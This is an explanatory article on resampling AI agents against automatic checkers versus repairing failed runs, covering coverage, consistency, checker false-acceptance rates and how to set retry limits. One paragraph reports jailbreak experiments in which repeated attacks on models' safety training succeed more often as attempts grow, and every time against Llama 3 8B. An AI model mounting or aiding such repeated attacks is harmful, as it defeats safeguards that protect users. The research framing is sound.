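# Retrying AI agents until an automatic checker accepts, compared with targeted repair

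## Retrying, checking and repairing: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model coupled to a program, called the scaffold, that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A coding agent might search a repository, read the results, edit a file, run a test and continue for dozens of steps. Agents fail often, but the same agent can fail at a task and then solve it on another attempt. Many developers therefore put the agent inside a loop, where an automatic procedure checks the output and the agent works on the task again if the output does not pass. The developer has to decide whether the agent should start over or correct the failed attempt.

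Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe a case that shows the options. They gave an agent running the model Qwen3-32B a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues on which automated tests decide whether the agent's patch (its change to the code) resolves the issue. The task called for one new method in the class `Paginator` of the web framework Django. The agent found the right file, inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed. A developer left with that patch could do any of the following:

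- Throw the patch away, restore the repository and run the agent again on the original task, without mentioning the failure.
- Show the agent its patch and the error message, and ask for a correction.
- Keep most of the patch and have the model rewrite only the suspect lines, here the misplaced method.
- Return to the step at which the run went wrong, keep everything before it, and continue from there.

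Starting again from scratch can work here. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task ten times at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model's output repeatable, and compared the failed run with one that succeeded. The two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then differed in wording. In the failed run, the agent searched only a single file, whose path it had assumed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and put the method in the right place. The case also suggests why it can be hard to identify "the step that went wrong". The misplaced method is the visible error, but the trouble may have begun with the narrow search.

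An *attempt* is one complete run of the agent on a task, from a clean starting state. A *checker*, which many papers call a verifier, is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a suite of tests, a proof checker or a second language model that grades the result. *Resampling*, also called blind retry or rerunning, means making a fresh attempt without showing the agent anything from the failed one. *Targeted repair* means changing the part or aspect of a failed attempt that seems to have gone wrong. It includes showing the agent its error, rewriting suspect lines and going back to an earlier step (*rollback*).

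A clean starting state is much easier to provide for a code repository than for a bank account. *AgentTether* (2026) defines agent repair as diagnosing and correcting defective runs without modifying the model or its environment. It distinguishes this from program repair because a faulty program is a fixed text with tests to run against it, while a faulty agent run may have no reliable test, may have failed because of a decision many steps earlier, and may have made changes in the outside world that are hard to reverse.

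### Random and systematic failure

Resampling helps only if the next attempt can turn out differently. A *random failure* often disappears on a fresh attempt, as the misplaced Django method did. A *systematic failure* recurs on most attempts, perhaps because the model lacks some knowledge or misreads the instruction the same way every time. Resampling mostly repeats a systematic failure, so fixing it requires a change to the agent, its instructions or its information.

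Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks from one run to the next. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and an agent that has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt both average 50%. With three independent attempts per task, the first agent still solves 50%, while the second solves 87.5% on average.

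It takes several runs to tell a deterministic failure from an intermittent one, and a few may not be enough. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, contains an expense-reimbursement task on which the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *SaaS-Bench* takes Doubao's scores as a sign of deterministic failure, which is plausible, but Gemini also scored 0.10 in its first two runs before scoring 0.70 in its third.

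An agent can also fail the same task repeatedly while making different mistakes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, on difficult web tasks. A complete rerun repeated the recorded failure 67.97% of the time, and in 41.42% of cases all three reruns repeated it. (A language model judged whether two failures were the same, so these figures are approximate.) Only 6.90% of cases reached an accepted answer within three reruns, so most of the reruns that avoided the original failure must have failed in another way. Of 54 runs that had succeeded at first, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

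### Four ways to count success

Suppose an agent makes three attempts at each of ten tasks, and the loop returns the first output that the checker accepts for each task. Suppose also that the checker accepts every right output and two wrong ones.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | The loop returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | attempt 1, right |
| 2 | right | right | right | attempt 1, right |
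| 3 | right | right | right | attempt 1, right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | attempt 1, right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | attempt 2, right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | attempt 3, right |
| 7 | wrong, but accepted | right | wrong | attempt 1, wrong |
| 8 | wrong | wrong, but accepted | wrong | attempt 2, wrong |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | nothing |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | nothing |

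*Coverage*, written pass@k in papers, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is right. Here k is 3, and coverage is 70% (tasks 1 to 7). *Consistency*, or pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task are right. Here it is 30% (tasks 1 to 3). Both measures depend on the agent and not on the checker.

The other two measures describe the loop. *Yield* is the share of tasks that end with an accepted output, which is 80%. *Precision* is the share of accepted outputs that are right, which is six of eight, or 75%. Six tasks end with a right output, one fewer than coverage would allow, because on task 7 the loop accepted a wrong output just before an attempt that would have been right.

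Some terms mean different things in different papers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" to mean how often one can pick out the right outputs from a collection. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, so an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it.

If an attempt at a task is right with probability p, and attempts are independent, then coverage on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and consistency is p^k. Using an agent's average success rate across tasks as p usually gives the wrong answer. Half of the thirty attempts in the table are right, and setting p to 0.5 for every task gives 87.5% coverage and 12.5% consistency, but the table's actual figures are 70% and 30%. The difference comes from tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

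Real agents show the same pattern more strongly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 ten times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on average 63.5% of attempts succeeded. In a typical set of five attempts, at least one succeeded on 76.2% of tasks, and all five succeeded on 49.1%. If every task had carried the same 63.5% chance of success, those figures would have been over 99% and about 10%. The agent failed all five attempts on about 24% of tasks and had mixed results on about 27%, and resampling is most useful on those mixed tasks.

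Such figures come from a small calculation. With N recorded attempts at a task, c of them right, the estimate averages over every possible set of k attempts:

coverage = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

consistency = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three right attempts out of ten and k = 2, coverage comes to 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and consistency to 3/45, or 7%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between the single-attempt rate and coverage as solutions that the agent can produce but does not produce consistently. It adds that coverage neither predicts nor limits what the agent could do after more training.

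### What a repair has to beat

When some failures are random, a second try alone raises the success rate. Comparing a repair method with an agent that got only one try therefore credits the repair with the gain from trying again. A fair comparison gives the other agent a fresh attempt with the same budget as the repair.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested a small code model of 1.5 billion parameters on 378 short programming tasks. The model solved 56.6% of them in a single try. With up to eight retries, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points. When it instead made up to eight fresh attempts at the original task, it solved 74.9%. Fresh attempts are the proper comparison for the retries, and relative to them the feedback lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.1 points.

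This leaves open which part of the feedback caused the loss. A *placebo control* can help answer that by giving the model the same extra attempt or edit without the useful information, much as a drug trial gives its control group a pill without the drug. Verma's placebo arm showed the model the failed program with only a notice that it was incorrect, and also reached 68.8%. For this model, the test output made no measurable difference, and the loss came from showing it the failed program at all.

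The placebo has to match the type of repair being tested. For repairs that rewrite suspect lines, Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, has the model rewrite an equally long stretch of code elsewhere in the same program. This checks whether a targeted edit succeeds merely because it is small. Jha also runs fresh attempts on the same tasks, since a well-placed edit could beat a badly placed one and still be a worse use of the budget than starting over. For rollback, Luan and colleagues resume some runs from a randomly chosen step.

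Repairs made during a run also need a control, because agents sometimes recover without help. *Sentry* (2026), a system that watches for failures and intervenes during the run, includes such a test. From each of 200 points where *Sentry* would have intervened, one copy of the run continued with the intervention and another without it. The agent recovered from the local problem in 60.5% of the copies with the intervention and 33.5% of those without it. The intervention therefore accounts for 27 percentage points, less than half of the 60.5% recovery rate.

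### Recovery blocks and their descendants

Trying, checking and trying again is much older than language models. *A program structure for error detection and recovery* (Horning, Lauer and colleagues, 1974) proposed a structure, later called a *recovery block*, that helps programs detect software errors and recover from them. It included a mechanism that automatically saves the information needed to restart. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978, first published in 1975) aimed the approach at mistakes in software design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

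A recovery block contains an acceptance test and two or more alternates, which are different routines for the same job. The program saves its state, runs one alternate and tests the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs the next alternate. If none passes, it signals an error. For example, a recovery block for square roots might try Newton's method, check the answer by squaring it, and fall back on slower bisection if the check fails. Avižienis, comparing designs for fault-tolerant software, notes that each service needs its own acceptance test. The rival design, N-version software, avoids this by running several versions and looking for a consensus among their outputs.

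The alternates differ because an ordinary program that fails on an input will usually fail on it again, so rerunning it rarely helps. Resampling an agent keeps the acceptance test but relies on the model's randomness, rather than deliberate diversity, to make the second try different. This takes less work than writing two programs, but it offers little protection against systematic failure.

Researchers revived the idea for code-writing models, using unit tests to decide which outputs to accept. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the current way of scoring agents to work on code generation by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and Chen and colleagues in 2021. The results of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, kept improving as the number of samples per problem rose to as many as a million. Brown and colleagues later showed similar gains from repeated sampling in mathematics and software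 repair.

Some coding products now let users request several attempts at a task. In OpenAI's Codex Cloud, each task gets a container with the repository's code, where the agent runs commands in a loop, writes code and runs tests, according to *Cloud environments*. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists an `--attempts` setting, which accepts values from one to four and defaults to one. OpenAI labels it "best-of-N", the usual name for making several attempts and choosing among them rather than stopping at the first acceptable one. In May 2026 the company still marked the command as experimental. The code editor Cursor has a `/best-of-n` command that, according to Cursor's *Worktrees*, gives the same task to several different models, each in its own copy of the repository. Using different models makes it closer to a recovery block, but the user, not an acceptance test, picks the winner.

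## How many attempts are worth making

If the checker never makes a mistake, an extra attempt cannot make the result worse, so the only reason to stop retrying is the time and compute another attempt would take.

If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, eight attempts give 94.2% coverage and nine give 96.0%, so a developer who wants 95% has to allow nine. The number of attempts needed for 95% is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For small p this is close to 3/p, with 29 attempts needed when p is 0.1 and 299 when p is 0.01.

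The loop rarely uses all nine attempts, because it stops at the first success. It always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on. With no limit, these probabilities add up to a mean of 1/p attempts, or 3.3 when p is 0.3. A limit of nine lowers the mean to 3.2.

All of this depends on attempts not affecting one another. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on business tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and reset the database before every attempt. Otherwise, a refund left over from one attempt could change the next attempt's chance of success.

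### Why the average success rate misleads

Real tasks do not all have the same p. Here are three imaginary agents that each succeed on 30% of single attempts.

| Attempts allowed | p = 0.3 on every task | p spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 | p = 0.6 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 47% |
| 9 | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

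The agent in the last column can never solve more than 50% of its tasks, because the other half are impossible for it. It also wastes the most effort. With a limit of nine attempts, it uses all nine on every impossible task and averages 10.7 attempts per solved task, compared with 3.3 for the agent whose tasks are all alike.

For a given average success rate, coverage is highest when every task has the same p. Any variation in p lowers coverage, because the higher success rates fall on tasks that a few retries would have solved anyway. Putting the average into the coverage formula therefore gives an upper bound, often far above the actual coverage.

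### Why coverage grows slowly

Brown and colleagues measured this growth in 2024. They made up to 250 independent attempts, each a complete agent run with the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, on every issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix touches only one file. The share of issues solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. A patch counted as correct if it passed the repository's own tests. Those tests gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the issues, but leaving these issues out made little difference.

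Most of those attempts added very little. Five attempts solved 29.6% of the issues, so the first four retries added almost 14 percentage points and the next 245 added about 26. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58%.

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming problems, which need only a single response. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Models of the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts. Where coverage rose, it usually rose smoothly, and a simple curve (the logarithm of coverage modelled as a power of the number of attempts) fitted most of the results.

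That smoothness is puzzling because, on any single task, the chance that all attempts have failed shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.3, each further attempt cuts that chance by 30%. Across a benchmark, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked Brown's data on 128 mathematics problems and found an exponential decline on each problem and a power law for the average.

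The hardest tasks explain this. A few attempts solve nearly all tasks with a high p, and after k attempts the unsolved tasks are mostly those with p below about 1/k. How fast coverage grows from there depends on how many tasks have such a low p. In the middle column of the table above, p is spread evenly, so half as many tasks have p below 1/20 as below 1/10. Doubling the attempts therefore roughly halves the number of unsolved tasks, and reaching 95% coverage takes 33 attempts.

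Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general rule that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions. An even spread of tasks has b = 1. With b = 0.3, there are many more very hard tasks, and each doubling of the attempts removes only 19% of the remaining failures. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law by rewriting the average in terms of the product pk.

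An exception in jailbreaking experiments, where each attempt is an attack on a model's safety training, supports this account. The failure rate of attacks fell as a power law in the number of attempts for most models, but it fell faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks on this model succeeded on every prompt within the attempt budget, so it had no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline.

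### What current agents gain from retries

Agents in 2026 start from much higher success rates, and the gain from retries differs widely among them. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents 250 code repositories containing security flaws. The agents had to find and fix the flaws without being told what or where they were, and each made four independent attempts per task. Automatic tests checked that known exploits now failed and that the software still worked. Three of the agents differed greatly in how their successes were spread across the attempts.

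| Agent | One attempt | Four attempts | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks four times out of four than any other agent, and it gained the least from retries, 8.6 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved fewer tasks than Astra on a single attempt but slightly more within four attempts. GLM 5.3 gained the most of the eleven agents, 21.6 points. Two agents with the same single-attempt score can therefore need different retry limits, and the number of tasks an agent solves on some attempts but not others is a better guide to the limit than that score.

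On other benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents can solve with retries varies with the type of work. On the game tasks of *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), many coding agents failed all three attempts on about half the tasks. On the business tasks of Li and colleagues, by contrast, Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.7% of tasks in a single attempt and 89.4% within twenty.

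When tasks remain unsolved after several attempts, changing the agent can help more than retrying again. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 of the 250 *CWE-bench* tasks, while the best of them alone solved 198. The three models had twelve attempts per task between them and the single model had four, so the comparison overstates the benefit of mixing models. Still, GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had failed four times.

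The scaffold matters too. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 at temperature 0 in two scaffolds. In R2E-Gym, it solved 35.4% of tasks in one attempt and 60.3% within five, the largest gain in their study. In their own minimal scaffold, it solved 63.8% in one attempt, more than it solved within five attempts in R2E-Gym.

### Why consistency can stay poor

Coverage can be high even when an agent has only a moderate chance p of succeeding on each attempt, but consistency is high only when p is close to 1. With five attempts at a task, an agent needs p of about 0.45 for a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 0.99 for a 95% chance of succeeding every time. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 on a hard task increases five-attempt coverage from 0 to 97%, but consistency only to 3%.

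Rabanser and colleagues looked for the second kind of progress. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task five times and was scored on twelve measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it will fail) and safety. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Even with the newest models, an agent's success and the amount of computation it used still varied a good deal from run to run.

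Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)^2 over the tasks, which gives 1 for a task that always has the same outcome and 0 for one that the agent solves half the time. A model's score therefore falls if it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time. This may partly explain why the smaller models were often as consistent as the larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models know more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and others might give different results.

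Newer benchmarks show that agents with equal coverage can differ greatly in consistency. *Bank-World* (2026) gave several models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the models labelled Grok and Sol each solved 20 of the tasks at least once, but Sol solved eight of them every time and Grok only one. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the tasks on all twenty attempts. Qwen3.8-27B had 89.4% coverage but solved only 10.9% of the tasks on all twenty.

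Consistency can also improve without coverage improving. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks of this kind. Training raised the single-attempt rate from 51.7% to 60.8%, but the two versions' coverage was statistically indistinguishable at five attempts and almost the same at twenty. Training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. A developer with a good checker can get some of the same benefit from retries.

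If the checker makes no errors and every attempt can start clean, the only drawback of poor consistency is that the agent needs more attempts. An agent that issues refunds in a live system can't restart cleanly, so its single-attempt success rate and consistency matter more than its coverage.

### Setting the limit from a pilot

A limit on attempts makes sense because p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies between tasks. Each failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. If every task had the same known p, failures would not change the chance of success, and either the first attempt would not be worth making or the loop should run until an attempt succeeds.

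A pilot can measure how quickly it falls. The developer collects a sample of tasks like those the loop will handle and runs the agent several times on each, always from a clean state. The model, prompt, time limit and checker must match those in the finished loop, since changing any of them can change p.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100 tasks in a pilot. It solves 34 tasks on all eight attempts, 12 on six, 10 on four, 6 on two and 8 on only one. It never solves the other 30. The middle column below shows the coverage estimator from the previous section, calculated for each task and then averaged. The last column shows each gain in coverage divided by the share of tasks still unsolved before that gain.

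| Attempt | Coverage so far | Chance that this attempt succeeds if all earlier ones failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 67.8% | 4.2% |
| 7 | 69.0% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 70.0% | 3.2% |

Another attempt is worth making if this chance, multiplied by the value of a solved task, exceeds the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $2 and a solved task is worth $25, the chance has to exceed 8%, and the limit should be three attempts. If a solved task is worth $50, the threshold is 4% and the limit is six. The second attempt succeeds less than a third as often as the first, so applying the average success rate of 50.5% to both would overestimate the value of retrying.

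Counting eight attempts at one task as eight separate tasks makes the errors in these estimates look too small. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* finds a standard error of 7.3 percentage points for the average success rate, while treating all 400 attempts as independent tasks gives 2.5. A simple remedy is to redraw the tasks at random many times, keeping all the attempts at a task together, and recompute the limit each time. If the limit varies between three and seven attempts, the pilot needs more tasks.

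The 30 tasks that the agent never solved may still be solvable, since a task with p = 0.1 fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Adding tasks to the pilot would not show what happens with more attempts. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task determine coverage only up to n attempts, however many tasks there are. They also give bounds for larger numbers of attempts. If a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after a larger number k lies between q^(k/n) and q. In the example, q is 30% after eight attempts, so coverage after sixteen could be anywhere from 70% to 91%, even before allowing for sampling error.

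A developer can narrow that range by making up to eight more attempts at each of the 30 unsolved tasks, stopping at the first success. The other 70 tasks need no more runs because they already count as solved within sixteen attempts. This approach takes at most 240 runs, compared with 800 for repeating the whole pilot.

For much larger limits, a forecast has to assume how p is distributed across tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each task. They also direct more of the pilot's attempts to the hardest tasks, because knowing whether an easy task has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects the forecast. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 actual attempts per task than forecasts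 made by extending a fitted power law.

A beta curve can still miss a few unusual tasks. Singh and Singh fitted one to success counts from 64 attempts at each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and used it to forecast the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The forecast was 0.001%, but the share estimated from 10,000 attempts was about 0.2%. Almost all of the difference came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. In the three other cases they examined, two models on harder mathematics problems and one model on competitive programming, the same method overestimated the failures. A developer setting a limit of three or six attempts doesn't need such a forecast, because a pilot of eight attempts is enough to measure the relevant chances directly.

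## What the checker's mistakes do to repeated attempts

The limits above assume that the checker never makes a mistake. If it sometimes accepts wrong outputs, each extra attempt gives the agent another chance to either solve the task or get a wrong output accepted, and the loop stops at whichever happens first.

### The precision of the first accepted output

The true acceptance rate t is the chance that the checker accepts a right output, and the false acceptance rate f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt can end in three ways:

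- The output is right and the checker accepts it, with probability pt.
- The output is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The checker rejects the output, with the remaining probability r = 1 − pt − (1 − p)f.

To return a right output on attempt j, the loop must see j − 1 rejections and then accept a right output, which has probability r^(j − 1) × pt. The probability of returning a wrong output on attempt j is r^(j − 1) × (1 − p)f. The factor r^(j − 1) cancels, so the share of right outputs among those accepted is the same on every attempt:

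precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Allowing more attempts raises the yield, 1 − r^k, but does not change precision. With p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the loop accepts an output on 32% of tasks with one attempt and 98% with ten. In both cases, 89% of the accepted outputs are correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same result for a system that generates all its outputs first and then picks one at random from those the checker accepted. The share of tasks that end with a correct output rises towards the checker's precision but cannot exceed it.

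Precision depends heavily on p. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by t/f, which is 19 for this checker. At p = 0.3, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 57 to 7, a precision of 89%. At p = 0.01, they rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, a precision of 16%. When a task's p is below 5%, an output this checker accepts is more likely to be wrong than right.

If the checker sometimes accepts wrong outputs, rejecting right ones lowers precision, because each rejection leads to another attempt that may produce a wrong output the checker accepts. In the example, lowering t from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces precision from 89% to 81%. When f is zero, rejecting right outputs only adds time.

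Even so, retries can make up for a low t but not a high f. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of published error rates, lists a language model that wrongly accepted 33.6% of solutions to mathematics problems and wrongly rejected 16.2%. It also lists AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, which wrongly accepted 2.0% and wrongly rejected 39.2%. Given ten attempts by an agent with p = 0.1, checking with the language model would return a right output on 22% of tasks and a wrong one on 78%. Checking with AceMath-7B-RM would return a right output on 43% and a wrong one on 13%. The 2.0% may be too low, because it comes from solutions with artificially inserted errors, but AceMath-7B-RM would still have higher precision if its true f were several times higher.

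### Why late acceptances are more often wrong

Precision stays constant only if every task has the same p. Suppose that half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.01, with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 for all of them. The checker accepts 32% of attempts at the easier tasks but only 5.9% of attempts at the harder ones, so the easier tasks leave the loop sooner. By the sixth attempt, about five in six of the remaining tasks are hard, and most acceptances on hard tasks are wrong.

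| Attempt | Share right among outputs accepted on this attempt | Precision if the loop stops here | Yield if the loop stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 19% |
| 2 | 74% | 76% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 43% |
| 4 | 65% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| 6 | 54% | 71% | 60% |
| 7 | 48% | 69% | 64% |
| 8 | 42% | 68% | 67% |
| 9 | 37% | 67% | 70% |
| 10 | 33% | 66% | 72% |

The second column should determine the limit on attempts. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a right one does good, an attempt is worth making only while more than half of the outputs accepted on that attempt are right, so the loop should stop after six. Out of 1,000 tasks, attempts seven to ten would add 47 right outputs and 67 wrong ones. Overall precision is still 66% after ten attempts, so it doesn't show that most outputs accepted in the last four are wrong.

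More generally, if a wrong acceptance costs c times what a right one earns, the share of acceptances that are right has to exceed c/(1 + c). At c = 2 the threshold is 67% and the limit is three attempts. At c = 4 the threshold is 80%, and even the first attempt falls short of it, so the agent should not work on these tasks with this checker. These limits assume that attempts are free. At the earlier prices of $2 per attempt and $25 per solved task, and with a wrong acceptance also costing $25, the limit falls from six attempts to two.

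*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) estimates how much a checker can help using "verifier gain", which is the checker's precision minus the model's success rate without a checker. It uses precision because accuracy converges to precision under unlimited resampling, which is true for any one task. Over a mix of tasks, every task eventually ends with an accepted output, so accuracy converges to the plain average of the tasks' precisions. In the example, that is the average of 89% and 16%, or 53%. A developer who measured precision from one attempt per task would get 78%, far above the accuracy that unlimited retries would reach.

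Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the predicted decline in the quality of mathematics solutions collected as training data. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the checker accepted a solution, then had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that graded the solutions showed the same trend but judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the last group, so a developer relying on such a judge could miss much of the problem. The researchers were mainly concerned with lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning leads to the right answer, and these would matter less in an application that needs only the answer.

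The worked example gives the checker the same t and f on every task, but real checkers vary. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as checkers recognise right answers less often on hard problems, while their ability to catch wrong answers shows no clear trend with difficulty. Late acceptances are therefore less likely to be right than in the table. If t were 0.5 on the hard tasks, only 9% of acceptances there would be right, rather than 16%. In Iyengar's data, however, one checker of software patches is more lenient on easy issues, and a lower f on hard tasks would slow the decline.

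### Resampling weak models against incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether a weak model can match a strong one by retrying until its program passes the tests. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, and extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. They used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests.

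The task in one exercise, for example, is to return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

The models ranged from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, with the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families in between. Each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. Stroebl and colleagues left out exercises on which some programs failed the original tests but passed the extended ones. The checker therefore never rejected a correct program (t = 1), so the experiment isolates the effect of false acceptances.

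Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those the checker accepted. The relationship was close to linear and held across model families. Because these wrong acceptances limit what resampling can achieve, many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The limits are less certain for the weakest models, which never produced a passing program on some exercises. Command Light produced none on many exercises, even after 1,000 attempts at each.

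Poor tests accounted for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these exercises.

Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best limit on attempts by giving a retry loop 1 point for returning a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for returning a wrong program. They deducted no points for the attempts themselves. They tried every limit up to 200 and averaged the score over 1,000 random orderings of each model's programs. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. At high enough penalties, the best choice was to make no attempts.

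They also built a model with two kinds of task, like the worked example above, and fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13, while f is 0.25. By the precision formula, 84% of acceptances on the first attempt are right, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The best limit is therefore three attempts if accepting a wrong program loses 0.7 times as much as accepting a right one gains, two if the loss equals the gain, and one if the loss is twice the gain. Precision falls much faster than in the earlier example because most easy tasks leave the loop after one attempt and f is five times higher.

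Real models varied more than this suggests. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. For those families, much higher limits on attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that the wrong programs that passed were worse written than the right ones. For every model, they more often broke instructions about naming, comments and line length.

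### What changes with stronger models

The cap on precision follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose checker has an f above zero. But the measured percentages come from models released by 2024 that were writing single functions, so they are a poor guide to what a current agent will do in a large repository.

The mix of easy and hard tasks that makes late acceptances less reliable still exists. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, solved more than half of the *CWE-bench* tasks on every attempt but never solved 52 of them. If it could not solve those 52 at all, a checker with an f of 5% would wrongly accept an output on about 21 of them within ten attempts.

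A stronger model can also raise f itself. Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues collected and calculated the chance that a wrong program passes the original HumanEval tests. This chance was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between success on a single attempt and f was 0.97. It was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and three models tested on competitive programming problems ranked in the same order on both measures.

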